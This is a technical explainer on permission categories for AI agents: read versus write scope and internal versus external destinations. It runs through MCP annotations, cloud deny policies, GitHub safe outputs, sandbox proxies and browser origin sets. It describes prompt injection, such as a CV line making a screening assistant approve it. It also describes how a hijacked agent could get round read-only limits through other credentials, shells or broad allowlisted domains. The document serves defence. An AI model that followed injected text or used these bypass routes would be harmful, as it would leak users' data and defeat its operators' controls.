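# Read, Write, Internal, External: Tool Scope and Destination Classes in Access Control for AI Agents

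## How an agent uses tools and what a permission category decides

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. The model requests actions, and the software carries them out and returns the results to the model. Each action is a call to a tool, a function that does something such as search files, fetch a web page or send an email. Access control for agents is the set of rules that determines which calls run immediately, which wait for a person's approval and which never run.

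Permission schemes commonly sort tools by two properties. Scope is whether a tool only reads or also writes, meaning that it changes something. Destination class is whether the system the tool reaches counts as internal, like a company's own file store, or external, like the open web, though where that line falls depends on the scheme. Together, these properties give four categories, and an administrator can set a rule for each. How much those rules protect depends on what happens to a tool's output after the call.

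### The agent loop

Coding agents from rival companies run almost the same loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* does the same for Claude Code. With the permission check as a step of its own, it goes like this:

1. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and the definitions of the available tools.
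2. The model produces either an answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for one or more tool calls. A request names a tool and gives its arguments. It has no effect yet.
3. The software checks the request against its permission rules.
4. If the request passes, the tool runs and returns a result.
5. The software adds the request and the result to the prompt and queries the model again, from step 2.

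Permission categories apply mainly at step 3. They can also apply at step 1, because when a deny rule names a whole tool, Claude Code leaves that tool out of the prompt and the model has no definition to call. Anthropic states that Claude Code enforces the rules, not the model, so an instruction in the prompt may shape what the model attempts but does not change what the software allows. Anthropic's kit for building agents puts each request through six checks in this order: hooks (the developer's own code), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback (a function that can put the question to a person). Because deny rules come before allow rules, a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule.

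The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A rule that blocks one tool therefore removes one way to reach a goal, but the agent may still be able to reach it with other tools in its toolset.

Step 5 matters more for permissions than any other step. The context is everything the model is given to produce its next output. GitHub's *The agent loop* notes that, for the company's Copilot agent, this includes all earlier tool calls and their results. A web page that the agent fetched on its second call is still in the context on its fortieth, in the same stream of text as the user's instructions. A session is the stretch of work in which an agent keeps one context. Sessions can be long, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a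 single message.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, put the loop into symbols. They write the agent as a function

$$(T, r) = \text{agent}(c, E)$$

where $c$ is the context, $E$ the set of results and messages that have just come in, $T$ the set of calls the agent now requests, and $r$ its reply in words. The calls and the reply then join the context, $c' = c \cup T \cup \{r\}$, new results arrive, and the cycle repeats until $T$ is empty. The function takes the whole of $c$. Nothing in it ties a given call to the user's request rather than to a paragraph in some file that the agent opened an hour ago.

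When the context nears its size limit, both Codex and Claude Code replace the older history with a condensed version, so early material may be shortened or lost. Claude Code can also hand a subtask to a subagent, a helper that starts with a fresh conversation and returns only its final response. Developers adopted both methods to save space in the main context, and neither uses permission rules to select what stays there.

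### Clients and servers in the Model Context Protocol

Many of an agent's tools come from outside the company that built the agent, most often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI-driven services. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits.

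In MCP, servers offer tools, and the agent's software lists and calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the agent's software into a host application, which holds the conversation with the model, and clients, which the host opens for each server, one apiece. People often use "client" for both. The client asks a server for its list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each, with a name, a plain-language description, a schema for the arguments and, optionally, annotations such as readOnlyHint that describe the tool's behaviour. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the name and the arguments, and passes the result back to the model.

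This layout determines where a permission check can run. A server receives only the calls that concern it and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history, and the specification makes it responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent. A mail server therefore cannot detect that the agent read a payroll file two calls earlier through another server, so only the host could apply a rule that depended on that fact.

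The protocol leaves much of the checking to whoever builds the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the client show the arguments before sending them to prevent malicious or accidental data leaks. It requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Servers may also limit their tool lists to match the caller's OAuth scopes, which are the permissions attached to a login token. In May 2026, the NSA found that many implementations required no authentication, and that those that did often failed to separate permission to read from permission to create, update or delete. Clients have to enforce that separation themselves when the server lacks it.

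The July 2026 version of MCP also removed sessions from the protocol, so each request to a server is now independent of the others. The agent's own session did not change, and its context still accumulates in the host.

### Prompt injection

If everything in the context can shape the next tool call, anyone who can get text into the context has some influence over what the agent does. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately uses this influence by placing instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker does not need an account on the system, because writing an email, web page or document that the agent later opens is enough. Untrusted content is any text that someone outside the user's and operator's control could have written, whether or not it contains an attack.

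*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it, and the system does. In a similar attack on databases, an attacker types commands into a form field meant only for data. Web developers fixed this by making the database engine treat the field as data whatever it contains. David C argues that no such fix is available for current language models, because a model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data; it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train models to favour the user's instructions, mark external text as external, or scan for known attacks. In his view, these measures make attacks harder but leave a residual risk that may never go away.

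He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, an agent's designer should ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker could call the agent's tools directly, and should limit the damage with safeguards that do not rely on a language model.

A category rule is a safeguard that the wording of an email can't alter, as long as ordinary code applies the rule by looking up the tool's class. The wording can still change which calls the model requests, so an attacker can choose among the calls that the rule allows.

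### Confidentiality and integrity

An agent can violate confidentiality, which concerns who learns information, or integrity, which concerns who changes it. If an agent closes the wrong customer's ticket, it violates integrity without revealing anything to an outsider. Sending that customer's address to a stranger leaves the records intact but violates confidentiality. Security practitioners call this exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it.

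An agent can leak confidential data even when no one is attacking it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, describe a user who asks an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The file-reading tool returns the full record, and the agent sends the auditor the card number and security code along with the date. They call the file tool a source, because data enters the context through it, and the email tool a sink, because data can leave through it. They tested 2,337 paths from a source to a sink across five existing agents, and 759 of them (about 32%) disclosed data that neither the user's intent nor the task required. A panel of language models judged what the task required, and the prompts were designed to exercise these paths, so the figure does not estimate how often such leaks happen in ordinary use, but it does suggest that the auditor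 example is not an isolated case.

The definitions don't guarantee that scope is about integrity and destination class is about confidentiality, though both are reasonable first guesses.

### Why schemes write rules for classes

Every permission scheme rests on the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its task needs. Ji and colleagues define this precisely for agents. For a user's request $q$, they let $T_q$ be the smallest set of calls that fulfils it, and any call outside $T_q$ is a privilege escalation. The definition covers a call's arguments as well as its tool, so sending an email with the right text to the wrong recipient counts as an escalation. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies also named privilege escalation as a danger in joint guidance on agents issued in May 2026.

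But nobody has $T_q$. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined" and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. It differs for every request, and for many requests it depends on what the agent finds along the way. For example, the assistant may need to open a second file only because of what the first one contains. An administrator who writes rules in advance therefore cannot list the calls that a later request will need.

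An administrator could write a rule for each tool if there were only a handful. But Lin and colleagues drew on 6,675 popular tools from one public MCP directory, and a server can change its list of tools while it is in use. Rules about arguments are even harder to write. Anthropic warns that patterns meant to constrain a command's arguments are "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to restrict a download program to GitHub addresses, which fails to recognise ordinary variants of the same request, such as one with an option placed before the address.

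Classes avoid both difficulties. A rule that external writes need approval covers even a tool the administrator has never heard of, if someone has put the tool in the right class. But classes are coarse, so permission for internal reads lets the agent open every file the search tool can reach, when the task may need only one. Scope and destination class also don't account for how sensitive the data is. An internal read can return the canteen menu or the payroll. The NSA recommends grouping tools by data sensitivity, with public tools for public data such as weather reports, and separate, explicitly controlled tools for health or financial records. An organisation can use both groupings together, but it then has more classes to maintain.

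### Four cells and five tools

Scope and destination class together make a table of four cells, here with one everyday tool in each.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the company's files | Fetch a public web page |
| Write | Update a support ticket | Send an email to a customer |

An administrator might let internal and external reads run without a prompt, let internal writes run but log them, and hold external writes until a person approves them. A cautious organisation might block a category altogether.

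Now take a support assistant, an agent that helps a company's staff answer customers. It has five tools.

| Tool | Scope | Destination class | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Read | Internal | Opens messages in the support mailbox |
| search_files | Read | Internal | Searches company documents |
| update_ticket | Write | Internal | Changes the record of a customer's case |
| fetch_page | Read | External | Retrieves a page from the web |
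| send_email | Write | External | Sends a message to any address |

The read_inbox tool is classed as internal because the mailbox belongs to the company. The mailbox holds private correspondence, but it also holds mail from strangers, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. The class records which system the tool reaches but does not record who wrote the text inside.

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived. The assistant opens the message with read_inbox, looks up the refund policy with search_files, checks the courier's tracking page with fetch_page, notes the delay with update_ticket and replies with send_email. This routine task touches all four cells. At each call, the client finds the tool's cell and applies its rule. By the time the assistant drafts its reply, the context holds the customer's message, an internal policy document and an external web page,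 and any of these can affect what the reply contains and where it goes.

Maintainers writing on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 observed that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, which a label on one tool cannot show. For each cell of the table, we therefore ask what harm a rule on that cell prevents when the client judges every call separately, and what harm it prevents when calls form a chain, with the output of one tool feeding the next.

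## Read or write: what the action category means and how it is enforced

The main technical definitions of a read differ on whether it may leave any trace. The support assistant's tools may therefore not divide as cleanly as they appear to into three that read and two, update_ticket and send_email, that write. Software can enforce a read-only limit at several points, some of which block far more than others.

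### Definitions of a read

MCP's annotations include four optional hints, each either true or false. One of them, openWorldHint, is about whether a tool deals with outside entities, so it bears on destination class. The other three describe scope, and the Model Context Protocol schema defines them like this:

| Annotation | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | The tool may modify its environment | false |
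| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | The tool only adds things | true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeated call may have a further effect | false |

The schema gives destructiveHint and idempotentHint a meaning only when readOnlyHint is false, since a tool that changes nothing cannot destroy data or change it twice. If a server's author writes no annotations, a client that follows the schema has to assume that the tool writes, that it may destroy data and that a second call may do further damage. Setting only destructiveHint to false still describes a tool that writes, because readOnlyHint is false by default.

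For search_files, readOnlyHint is enough. The right hints for update_ticket depend on what it changes. If it only appends notes to a case, it is additive but not idempotent, because calling it twice leaves a duplicate note. If it sets the case's status to "closed", it is not purely additive, because it overwrites the old status, but it is idempotent, because a second identical call changes nothing further.

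The same distinction is much older on the web. HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request pages, gives every request a method, such as GET to retrieve something or DELETE to remove it. *HTTP Semantics*, the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), calls a method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. Because this definition depends on what the client asks for, a request is still safe if the server logs it.

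HTTP also has idempotent methods, which software can repeat automatically when a connection fails before the answer arrives. These include DELETE and every safe method. In June 2026, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) added a safe, idempotent method whose request carries content for the server to process. Developers have often sent long or complicated searches with POST, which is not a safe method, so a filter that classified requests by method alone would have treated those searches as writes.

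SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues for controlling tool calls, labels each tool's action as READ, WRITE or EXECUTE. A separate label grades the sensitivity of the operation's impact as low, moderate or high. MCP has no equivalent of EXECUTE, so a tool that runs code is classed only as not read-only. The sensitivity label also lets an administrator distinguish minor writes from serious ones, for which MCP offers only destructiveHint.

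### Additive, destructive and irreversible writes

MCP's distinction between additive and destructive updates depends on whether the old data survives. It does not record whether anyone can undo the change, which is often a different matter. The send_email tool adds a message and deletes nothing, so its author could fairly set destructiveHint to false, although nobody can reliably take back an email once it has arrived. Deleting a file from a store that keeps old versions is destructive, but an administrator can quickly restore the file. The HTTP standard defines DELETE as removing the link between an address and its content, whether or not the server also destroys the content.

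According to the maintainers' post on the Model Context Protocol blog, a client might skip the confirmation dialog for a tool annotated as read-only, show a warning before running one annotated as destructive, and retry one annotated as idempotent after a failure. Under this scheme, the client would warn the user before a tool deletes a recoverable file, but not before an email tool correctly labelled as additive sends a message.

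An administrator can choose better safeguards for writes by asking how a mistake could be repaired. Someone can usually remove an unwanted note or label later, so additive writes like these can often run with a log and a limit on their number. Destructive writes are tolerable if the administrator has checked that restoring from a backup works. An irreversible write needs a safeguard before it runs, because logging a payment does not return the money. Idempotence also matters for payments, because without it a client that retries after a lost connection may pay twice.

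Tools that take irreversible actions have become much easier to find. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) catalogued public MCP tools for the UK AI Security Institute and found that the number of servers able to execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The trend is towards cryptocurrency, which offers fewer ways to reverse a payment. Stein proposes that later classifications separate actions by reversibility, duration and consequence.

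### From a label to a refusal

The weakest form of enforcement is a label that the client reads. The protocol's maintainers say that annotations "aren't enforcement", and they assign hard guarantees to network controls and sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment). A label can affect a tool call only if the client decides whether to allow the call, and many clients don't. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. About 91% logged at least part of what happened, but only 37.2% had an approval step that blocks a tool call until someone agrees to it. In the rest, the model can call any enabled tool, whatever its annotations. Even with an approval step, a hijacked agent (one following injected instructions) can still write if the person clicks "approve" or if a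 tool that writes is labeled read-only.

An operator can instead start the server in a read-only mode, in which it runs none of its write tools. GitHub offers such a mode, and the maintainers say about 17% of users enable it. This protects better than a label because the write fails even if the client does nothing to prevent it. But the mode covers only one server, so a hijacked agent may be able to make the same change through another server or a shell. If the read-only server's login token has permission to write, the agent can also bypass the protection by finding another way to use that token.

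A credential that cannot write removes this problem. The service checks the permissions of the token or database role on every request, regardless of which tool sent it or how that tool was labeled. If a database role may only select rows, a command to delete them produces an error. The NSA often found that MCP servers did not separate read and write permissions, but an operator can often add that separation by giving the server a credential with fewer permissions. A hijacked agent can still read everything the role can read. It can also use any other credential it can reach, and an agent on a developer's laptop may have several.

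A cloud platform can also refuse the call under a rule that an administrator sets for everyone. Such a rule is stronger than a read-only token in one respect, because it still applies when a developer gives an agent an account with more permissions than it needs. Whether it is stronger overall depends on how many routes to the data it covers.

### Google Cloud's deny policy

Google Cloud runs MCP servers for its own services, including BigQuery, its database for large-scale analysis. An administrator can attach a deny policy to one project, to a folder of projects or to the whole organisation. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that applies to every caller and refuses an MCP tool call whenever this condition holds:

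```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The condition fetches the tool's isReadOnly attribute. If the attribute is missing, the condition uses the `false` inside the brackets, so a tool without a label counts as one that writes, and the caller gets an error. MCP's defaults also treat an unlabeled tool as one that writes, but a client can ignore them. Google runs this check on its side, where neither the client's settings nor anything in the agent's context can alter it.

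The policy does not apply to MCP servers outside Google Cloud, so an agent that also uses a third-party file server can still write there. It also can't control the Resource Manager MCP server, because the platform checks the permission at the project level and Resource Manager operates above that level.

A subtler gap is that an agent may be able to reach the same data without MCP. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* explains that an MCP call needs both a general permission to call MCP tools and the ordinary permission for the underlying resource, such as permission to look up BigQuery datasets. The read-only attribute affects only the general MCP permission. If the agent has a shell and its account may also write to BigQuery, a hijacked agent could skip MCP and make the change through BigQuery's ordinary interface, where the policy does not apply. An administrator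 can close this route by removing the account's write permission on the data itself, which is the credential limit again. The deny policy is therefore best as a backstop for accounts with overly broad permissions, and it works fully only for agents with no other route to the data.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

Many agents are useful only if their work leads to something being written. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which adds agents to GitHub's service for running automated jobs on a code repository (GitHub Actions), lets the agent read and has a different program do the writing. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an action runs in the same trust domain by default, so a rogue agent could interfere with MCP servers, get at authentication secrets and contact arbitrary machines on the network. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* therefore defines the agent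 as a process in an untrusted context, and the design does not depend on the agent resisting an injection.

A run has three stages:

1. The workflow's author declares which parts of the repository the agent may read, and lists the kinds of write that the workflow may produce, such as creating an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and tasks) or adding a comment. GitHub calls these "safe outputs".
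2. The agent's job runs with read-only permissions. When the agent wants to write, it files a structured request, which has no effect yet.
3. After the agent has finished, the requests pass through redaction, detection and sanitisation steps, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry out those that the configuration allows.

GitHub says that even a fully compromised agent cannot modify the repository directly. A hijacked agent can still file requests, however, and a request that looks legitimate will probably go through. GitHub's engineers give the examples of an agent that floods a repository with pointless issues and proposed code changes, and one that adds objectionable links, which GitHub maintainers would then have to clean up.

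The remaining damage therefore depends on the list of permitted outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes limits on each kind of operation, so a workflow that may add one comment per run can, at worst, add one bad comment per run. But according to the same page, configured outputs may also publish content, change metadata or automatically merge pull requests (proposed code changes) into the project. If a workflow merges without review, a hijacked agent that can get a harmful change past the checks has in effect written to the repository, even though its own job never had write permission. Separation is most valuable when the permitted writes are few, small and easy to reverse, or when a person reviews any that are larger or harder to reverse.

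### Tools whose scope depends on the argument

All these controls assume that someone can tell which operations are writes. That is easy for a tool with one fixed job, such as search_files, but harder for a tool whose effect depends on its input. A shell tool runs whatever command the model supplies, so it can list a folder's contents on one call and delete the folder on the next. A tool that accepts SQL, the standard language for database commands, can fetch a customer's record or erase the whole table. Code interpreters have the same problem more broadly because they run whatever code the model writes.

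A fixed label on such a tool has to describe the worst case, so readOnlyHint should be false. A strict read-only policy then blocks the whole tool, including the harmless uses most people installed it for. If the administrator makes an exception for the tool, that also allows deletion.

Software could inspect the argument instead. Ji and colleagues keep arguments out of SEAgent's labels because an attacker may be able to manipulate what the model writes in them. Their rules can still match arguments against a pattern, for example to check that a web address belongs to a particular site. Such patterns have the weakness Anthropic warned of, since the same command can take many forms. A group of companies working on MCP annotations also plans to consider whether a server should evaluate some annotations when a tool is called instead of declaring them once.

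For databases, a more reliable solution is to offer two tools. One accepts any query but connects with a role that can only run SELECT statements. The other requires approval and connects with a role that can write. The database then enforces the first tool's read-only label, so nobody has to parse the SQL.

Tools that operate a computer's screen are even harder to classify as read or write. The argument of a mouse click is a position, and a click at a given position might open a menu or confirm an order. The client can't distinguish the two from the argument alone and would have to know what was on the screen at that moment. Stein similarly contrasts a cryptocurrency transfer tool, whose risks are clear, with a browser tool, which can download a file the user needs or a piece of malware. People can review calls to such a tool one by one, but Stein expects this to become laborious as the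 tools spread.

### Side effects of reads, and "write" permissions that change no content

Some operations are misclassified even though their arguments are fully visible. Suppose read_inbox marks each message as read when the assistant opens it. The operation is safe under HTTP's test if the client asked only to see the message. Its classification under MCP's test depends on whether the "unread" flag belongs to the tool's environment, a term the schema doesn't define. The flag matters to a colleague who finds new mail by looking for unread messages.

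Fetching a web address can have larger effects, such as deleting data. The HTTP standard gives the example of an address ending in "page?do=delete", where fetching the page triggers a deletion. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such an action for safe methods, such as GET. If the owner doesn't, any program that fetches every link it finds, perhaps to build a search index, will delete pages as it goes. An agent with fetch_page can cause the same deletions. The tool sends only GET requests, so its label is correct by the HTTP definition, but the outcome still depends on whether the site's owner followed the standard.

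GitHub's id-token permission is the opposite case. Its only valid values are "write" and "none". The "write" value lets a workflow request a short-lived token for logging in to an outside cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, but doesn't let it change anything in the repository. Someone who checked only whether a workflow can alter the code would therefore consider the permission harmless. But if the agent's job can obtain the token, a hijacked agent may be able to do whatever the cloud provider allows the token's holder to do, which could include deleting servers. The id-token permission doesn't have to go through safe outputs, though GitHub's software reminds the workflow's author to check the cloud provider's trust settings.

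A permission called copilot-requests likewise accepts only "write". It lets the workflow run GitHub's Copilot models and bill the use to the organisation's plan, so misuse would cost the organisation money. In both cases the word "write" is a poor guide to the possible harm, so an administrator has to ask what the permission lets its holder obtain or spend, as well as alter.

### How many of the installed tools act

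Stein's study is the largest attempt so far to measure what share of agent tools can write. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein had a language model sort the tools into three kinds, following a taxonomy from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools directly modify external environments. Fourteen human validators, who each labelled 100 tools, agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

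Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, and perception tools about 51%. But between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total usage. (A chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same research, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Among servers from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

"Usage" here means downloads from the two main public registries of JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and the data do not include individual tool calls. Each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a developer installs a browser server with ten action tools and the agent only looks at pages, the figures still record ten uses of action tools. Stein cautions that the data leave out many servers that run remotely, so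 they may mostly show what developers are trying out. The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but it does not show that 65% of agents' calls change something.

"Action" also doesn't match "write" exactly. The taxonomy counts logging in to a site as an action, although it may change nothing there. It puts memory tools under reasoning, even though a tool that saves a note for later changes what is stored. An administrator who relied on readOnlyHint would probably classify the login as read-only and the note-saving tool as a write.

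Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools for controlling browsers and computers. This cause matters more for access control than the exact size of the rise, because it means the fastest growth has been in the tools whose scope is hardest to determine in advance. General-purpose servers hold only about 14% of the published tools but account for 45% of downloads over the whole period, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved the ability to act. Stein's validators agreed with the language model only 72% of the time on whether a server counted as general-purpose.

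### What a read-only limit guarantees

A correctly enforced read-only limit guarantees that the agent's calls don't change the systems the limit covers. The limit must apply to every route by which the agent can reach a system, so in practice none of the credentials available to the agent can allow it to write there. The service must also treat every change the administrator cares about as a write, including small ones like a change to the "unread" flag.

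Under those conditions, the guarantee is strong. If no single call can change the ticket system, no sequence of calls can either, regardless of who wrote the text that prompted it. Injected instructions cannot add a permission that the credential lacks. For example, if the support assistant loses update_ticket, keeps a token that can only read tickets, and has no other way into the ticket system, no customer's email can make it close a case.

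Read-only access protects the integrity of data, but a tool that only reads can still send data out. The protection is also limited to the systems it covers. A read-only role on the ticket database does not protect the file store, and it does not prevent an employee from closing the wrong case after reading a false summary that the assistant wrote.

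## Internal or external: what the destination category means and how it is enforced

Destination class is meant to describe where an agent's calls go, which affects who learns the data the agent reads. But "external" has at least four meanings, and a tool can be internal under one and external under another.

### Four places to draw the line

If an administrator defines "internal" as the machine running the agent, every network service is external, including the company's own. Defining it as the company network makes the intranet internal but excludes a document store that the company rents from a cloud provider. For a company that keeps most of its records in rented services, it fits better to define "internal" as the accounts the company controls. This includes the rented store, wherever its servers are.

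The boundary can also depend on who receives the data. A message to a colleague is then internal and a message to a stranger is external, even though both leave through the same mail server. This definition comes closest to what confidentiality means, but it is also the hardest to express as a fixed label on a tool, because the recipient can change with every call.

MCP's annotation for destination, openWorldHint, is true if a tool interacts with an open world of external entities and false if its domain is closed. The default is true, so a client that follows the schema treats an unlabelled tool as external. The maintainers acknowledge on the Model Context Protocol blog that "external" might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything outside a corporate network, depending on where the server runs. They also point out that the hint matters as much after a call as before it, because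 an open-world tool can return text that anyone might have written. The hint therefore covers both the risk of sending data out and the risk of bringing in text written by an attacker.

OpenAI uses the same hint for plugins, the packages of tools that developers publish for ChatGPT and Codex. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the hint is true for tools that interact with public or open-ended entities, including web search and any tool that can send to arbitrary destinations. A tool confined to a private account, workspace or catalogue may use false, even if another company hosts it, so the line here is drawn around accounts. Under a broader passage elsewhere in OpenAI's developer documentation, developers should apply the label to tools that interact with external systems or accounts. A developer who connects ChatGPT to a user's private calendar at another company could set the hint to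 false under the guidelines, but would probably set it to true under the broader wording.

In SEAgent, Ji and colleagues sort tools into three groups by what they operate on. LOCAL tools use the machine's own resources, such as files, EXTERNAL tools use outside web services or APIs, and PHYSICAL tools control hardware, such as a door lock. MCP has no equivalent of PHYSICAL, and a lock is hard to classify by where data goes. It may be on the company's own network, and unlocking it for an intruder sends no data to anyone. SEAgent uses separate labels for whether a tool's output is personal and whether it may contain malicious text, so the destination label doesn't have to cover either.

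### The support assistant under two definitions

Suppose that the support assistant runs on the machine that stores the company's documents, and that outside providers host the mailbox and the ticket system. Its five tools then come out like this:

| Tool | Line around the machine | Line around the company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | External | Internal |
| search_files | Internal | Internal |
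| update_ticket | External | Internal |
| fetch_page | External | External |
| send_email | External | External |

Only the labels on read_inbox and update_ticket differ between the two definitions. If "external" means outside the machine, a rule that holds external writes for approval would interrupt the assistant at every ticket note. If it means outside the user's accounts, those interruptions disappear, but a client that scrutinises whatever external tools return would also stop checking incoming mail, much of which strangers write. For this assistant, the wider meaning, outside the machine, is too strict for outgoing data and about right for incoming text.

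If destinations were classed as internal or external by who receives the data, send_email would have no fixed class, since it can write to a colleague or a customer. The class of update_ticket would depend on whether customers can see the notes.

### Allowlists and outbound proxies

Coding agents often enforce a destination limit on the network connection itself, so it holds whatever label a tool carries. The usual method is an allowlist of domains and an outbound proxy, a program through which all traffic has to pass on its way out. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the process for a shell command that runs in the sandbox:

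1. The operating system starts the command without a direct route to the network. On Linux, the command gets a separate network space with no connection to the user's network. On a Mac, the system by default blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
2. Claude Code sets variables that direct the command's traffic to the proxy, which runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. Programs that ignore these variables, such as most database drivers, cannot connect at all.
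3. The proxy compares the hostname that the command requested with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty. When a command needs an unlisted host, the usual response is to ask the user, but an administrator can have the proxy refuse instead.
4. If the name passes, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, including the one at which a cloud server finds information about itself.
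5. The proxy forwards the encrypted traffic without examining the contents.

Step 4 deals with names that look external but lead to an internal system. Earlier versions of Claude Code connected to whatever address an allowed name pointed to, so whoever controlled the name could direct a command to a service on the user's own machine. The check still lets an allowed intranet name connect to a private company address.

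The operating system and the proxy apply this limit to the running process, so the model can't get past it by persuasion. However, the sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A hijacked agent that can't reach a host from the shell may therefore reach it through another tool. An administrator can prevent this by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine with its own network limits.

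OpenAI's Codex has a stricter default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts for a cloud task have full internet access, but the agent has none unless the user turns it on. The user can then start from an empty allowlist, choose a preset of about 70 domains that software projects commonly need, or allow everything. Another setting permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which combines a limit on destination with a limit on scope, though a GET request can carry data in its URL. On a developer's own computer, OpenAI also turns off network access for commands by default and offers a proxy with rules for each domain. Inside the company, OpenAI allows the destinations it expects Codex to need, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

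A domain on such a list can cover more than the administrator intended. When a user adds a domain to the allowlist of the firewall for GitHub's Copilot coding agent, the firewall also allows every subdomain. This is convenient for a company's own package server, but if the domain belongs to a hosting service that gives each customer a subdomain, the firewall allows every customer's subdomain. OpenAI's rules for web pages embedded in plugins avoid this mistake by treating separate customers of a shared host as different domains.

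The proxy also can't tell what a program does on a site, because it usually sees only the site's name. Docker, whose sandboxes for agents filter traffic in a similar way, warns that an agent could send data out through user-generated content on a broad domain such as github.com. Codex's preset includes that domain. Anthropic gives the same warning and adds that a program may be able to use domain fronting, which means naming an allowed site when it opens a connection and then reaching a different site through it. A company can reduce this risk with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but that proxy then handles every password and document that passes through it.

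### Agent Origin Sets in Chrome

Browsers restrict destinations through the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995 and stops a script on one website from reading or changing the content of another. An origin is roughly a site's address, including its protocol and port. If a user has a bank's site and a malicious page open at once, the policy stops the malicious page from reading the bank's data. An agent that can read and type into both pages could copy the bank's data into the malicious one. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the policy to agents for this reason.

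A strict extension would block much of what people want from a browser agent, such as copying ingredients from a recipe site into a supermarket basket. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's compromise, called Agent Origin Sets, which gives each task its own list of permitted origins. The model that plans the task proposes sites to use. A gating function, which is never exposed to untrusted web content, decides which of them are relevant and places each in one of two sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome can keep content from any other origin, such as an advertisement embedded in a shop's page, from reaching the model.

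For the recipe task, the recipe site would be read-only and the supermarket read-writable. A malicious recipe could still make the agent add the wrong items to the basket, but it could not send the agent to the user's bank. Chrome also checks addresses that the model writes and restricts them to known, public ones, since a made-up address could contain private information.

The design limits the sites that can take part in a leak, but data can still move between the sites in the sets. If a task needs both webmail and a shop, and both are read-writable, the sets don't stop text from an email ending up in a form at the shop. The protection also depends on the gating function's judgement of relevance, and a model makes at least part of that judgement. Parker reported that the first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part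 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described a limit to origins relevant to the task, along with controls that let companies block agents from transferring sensitive data, as they do with employees.

### A test of seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested whether browser agents respect the boundary between sites. In late January and early February 2026, they tried seven products: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They built test pages on two domains, some with a page from one domain embedded in a page from the other. They manually prompted each agent to summarise pages, answer questions and fill in text fields, and recorded what it read and did. They presented the results at a workshop in Rio de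 Janeiro on April 26, according to the university.

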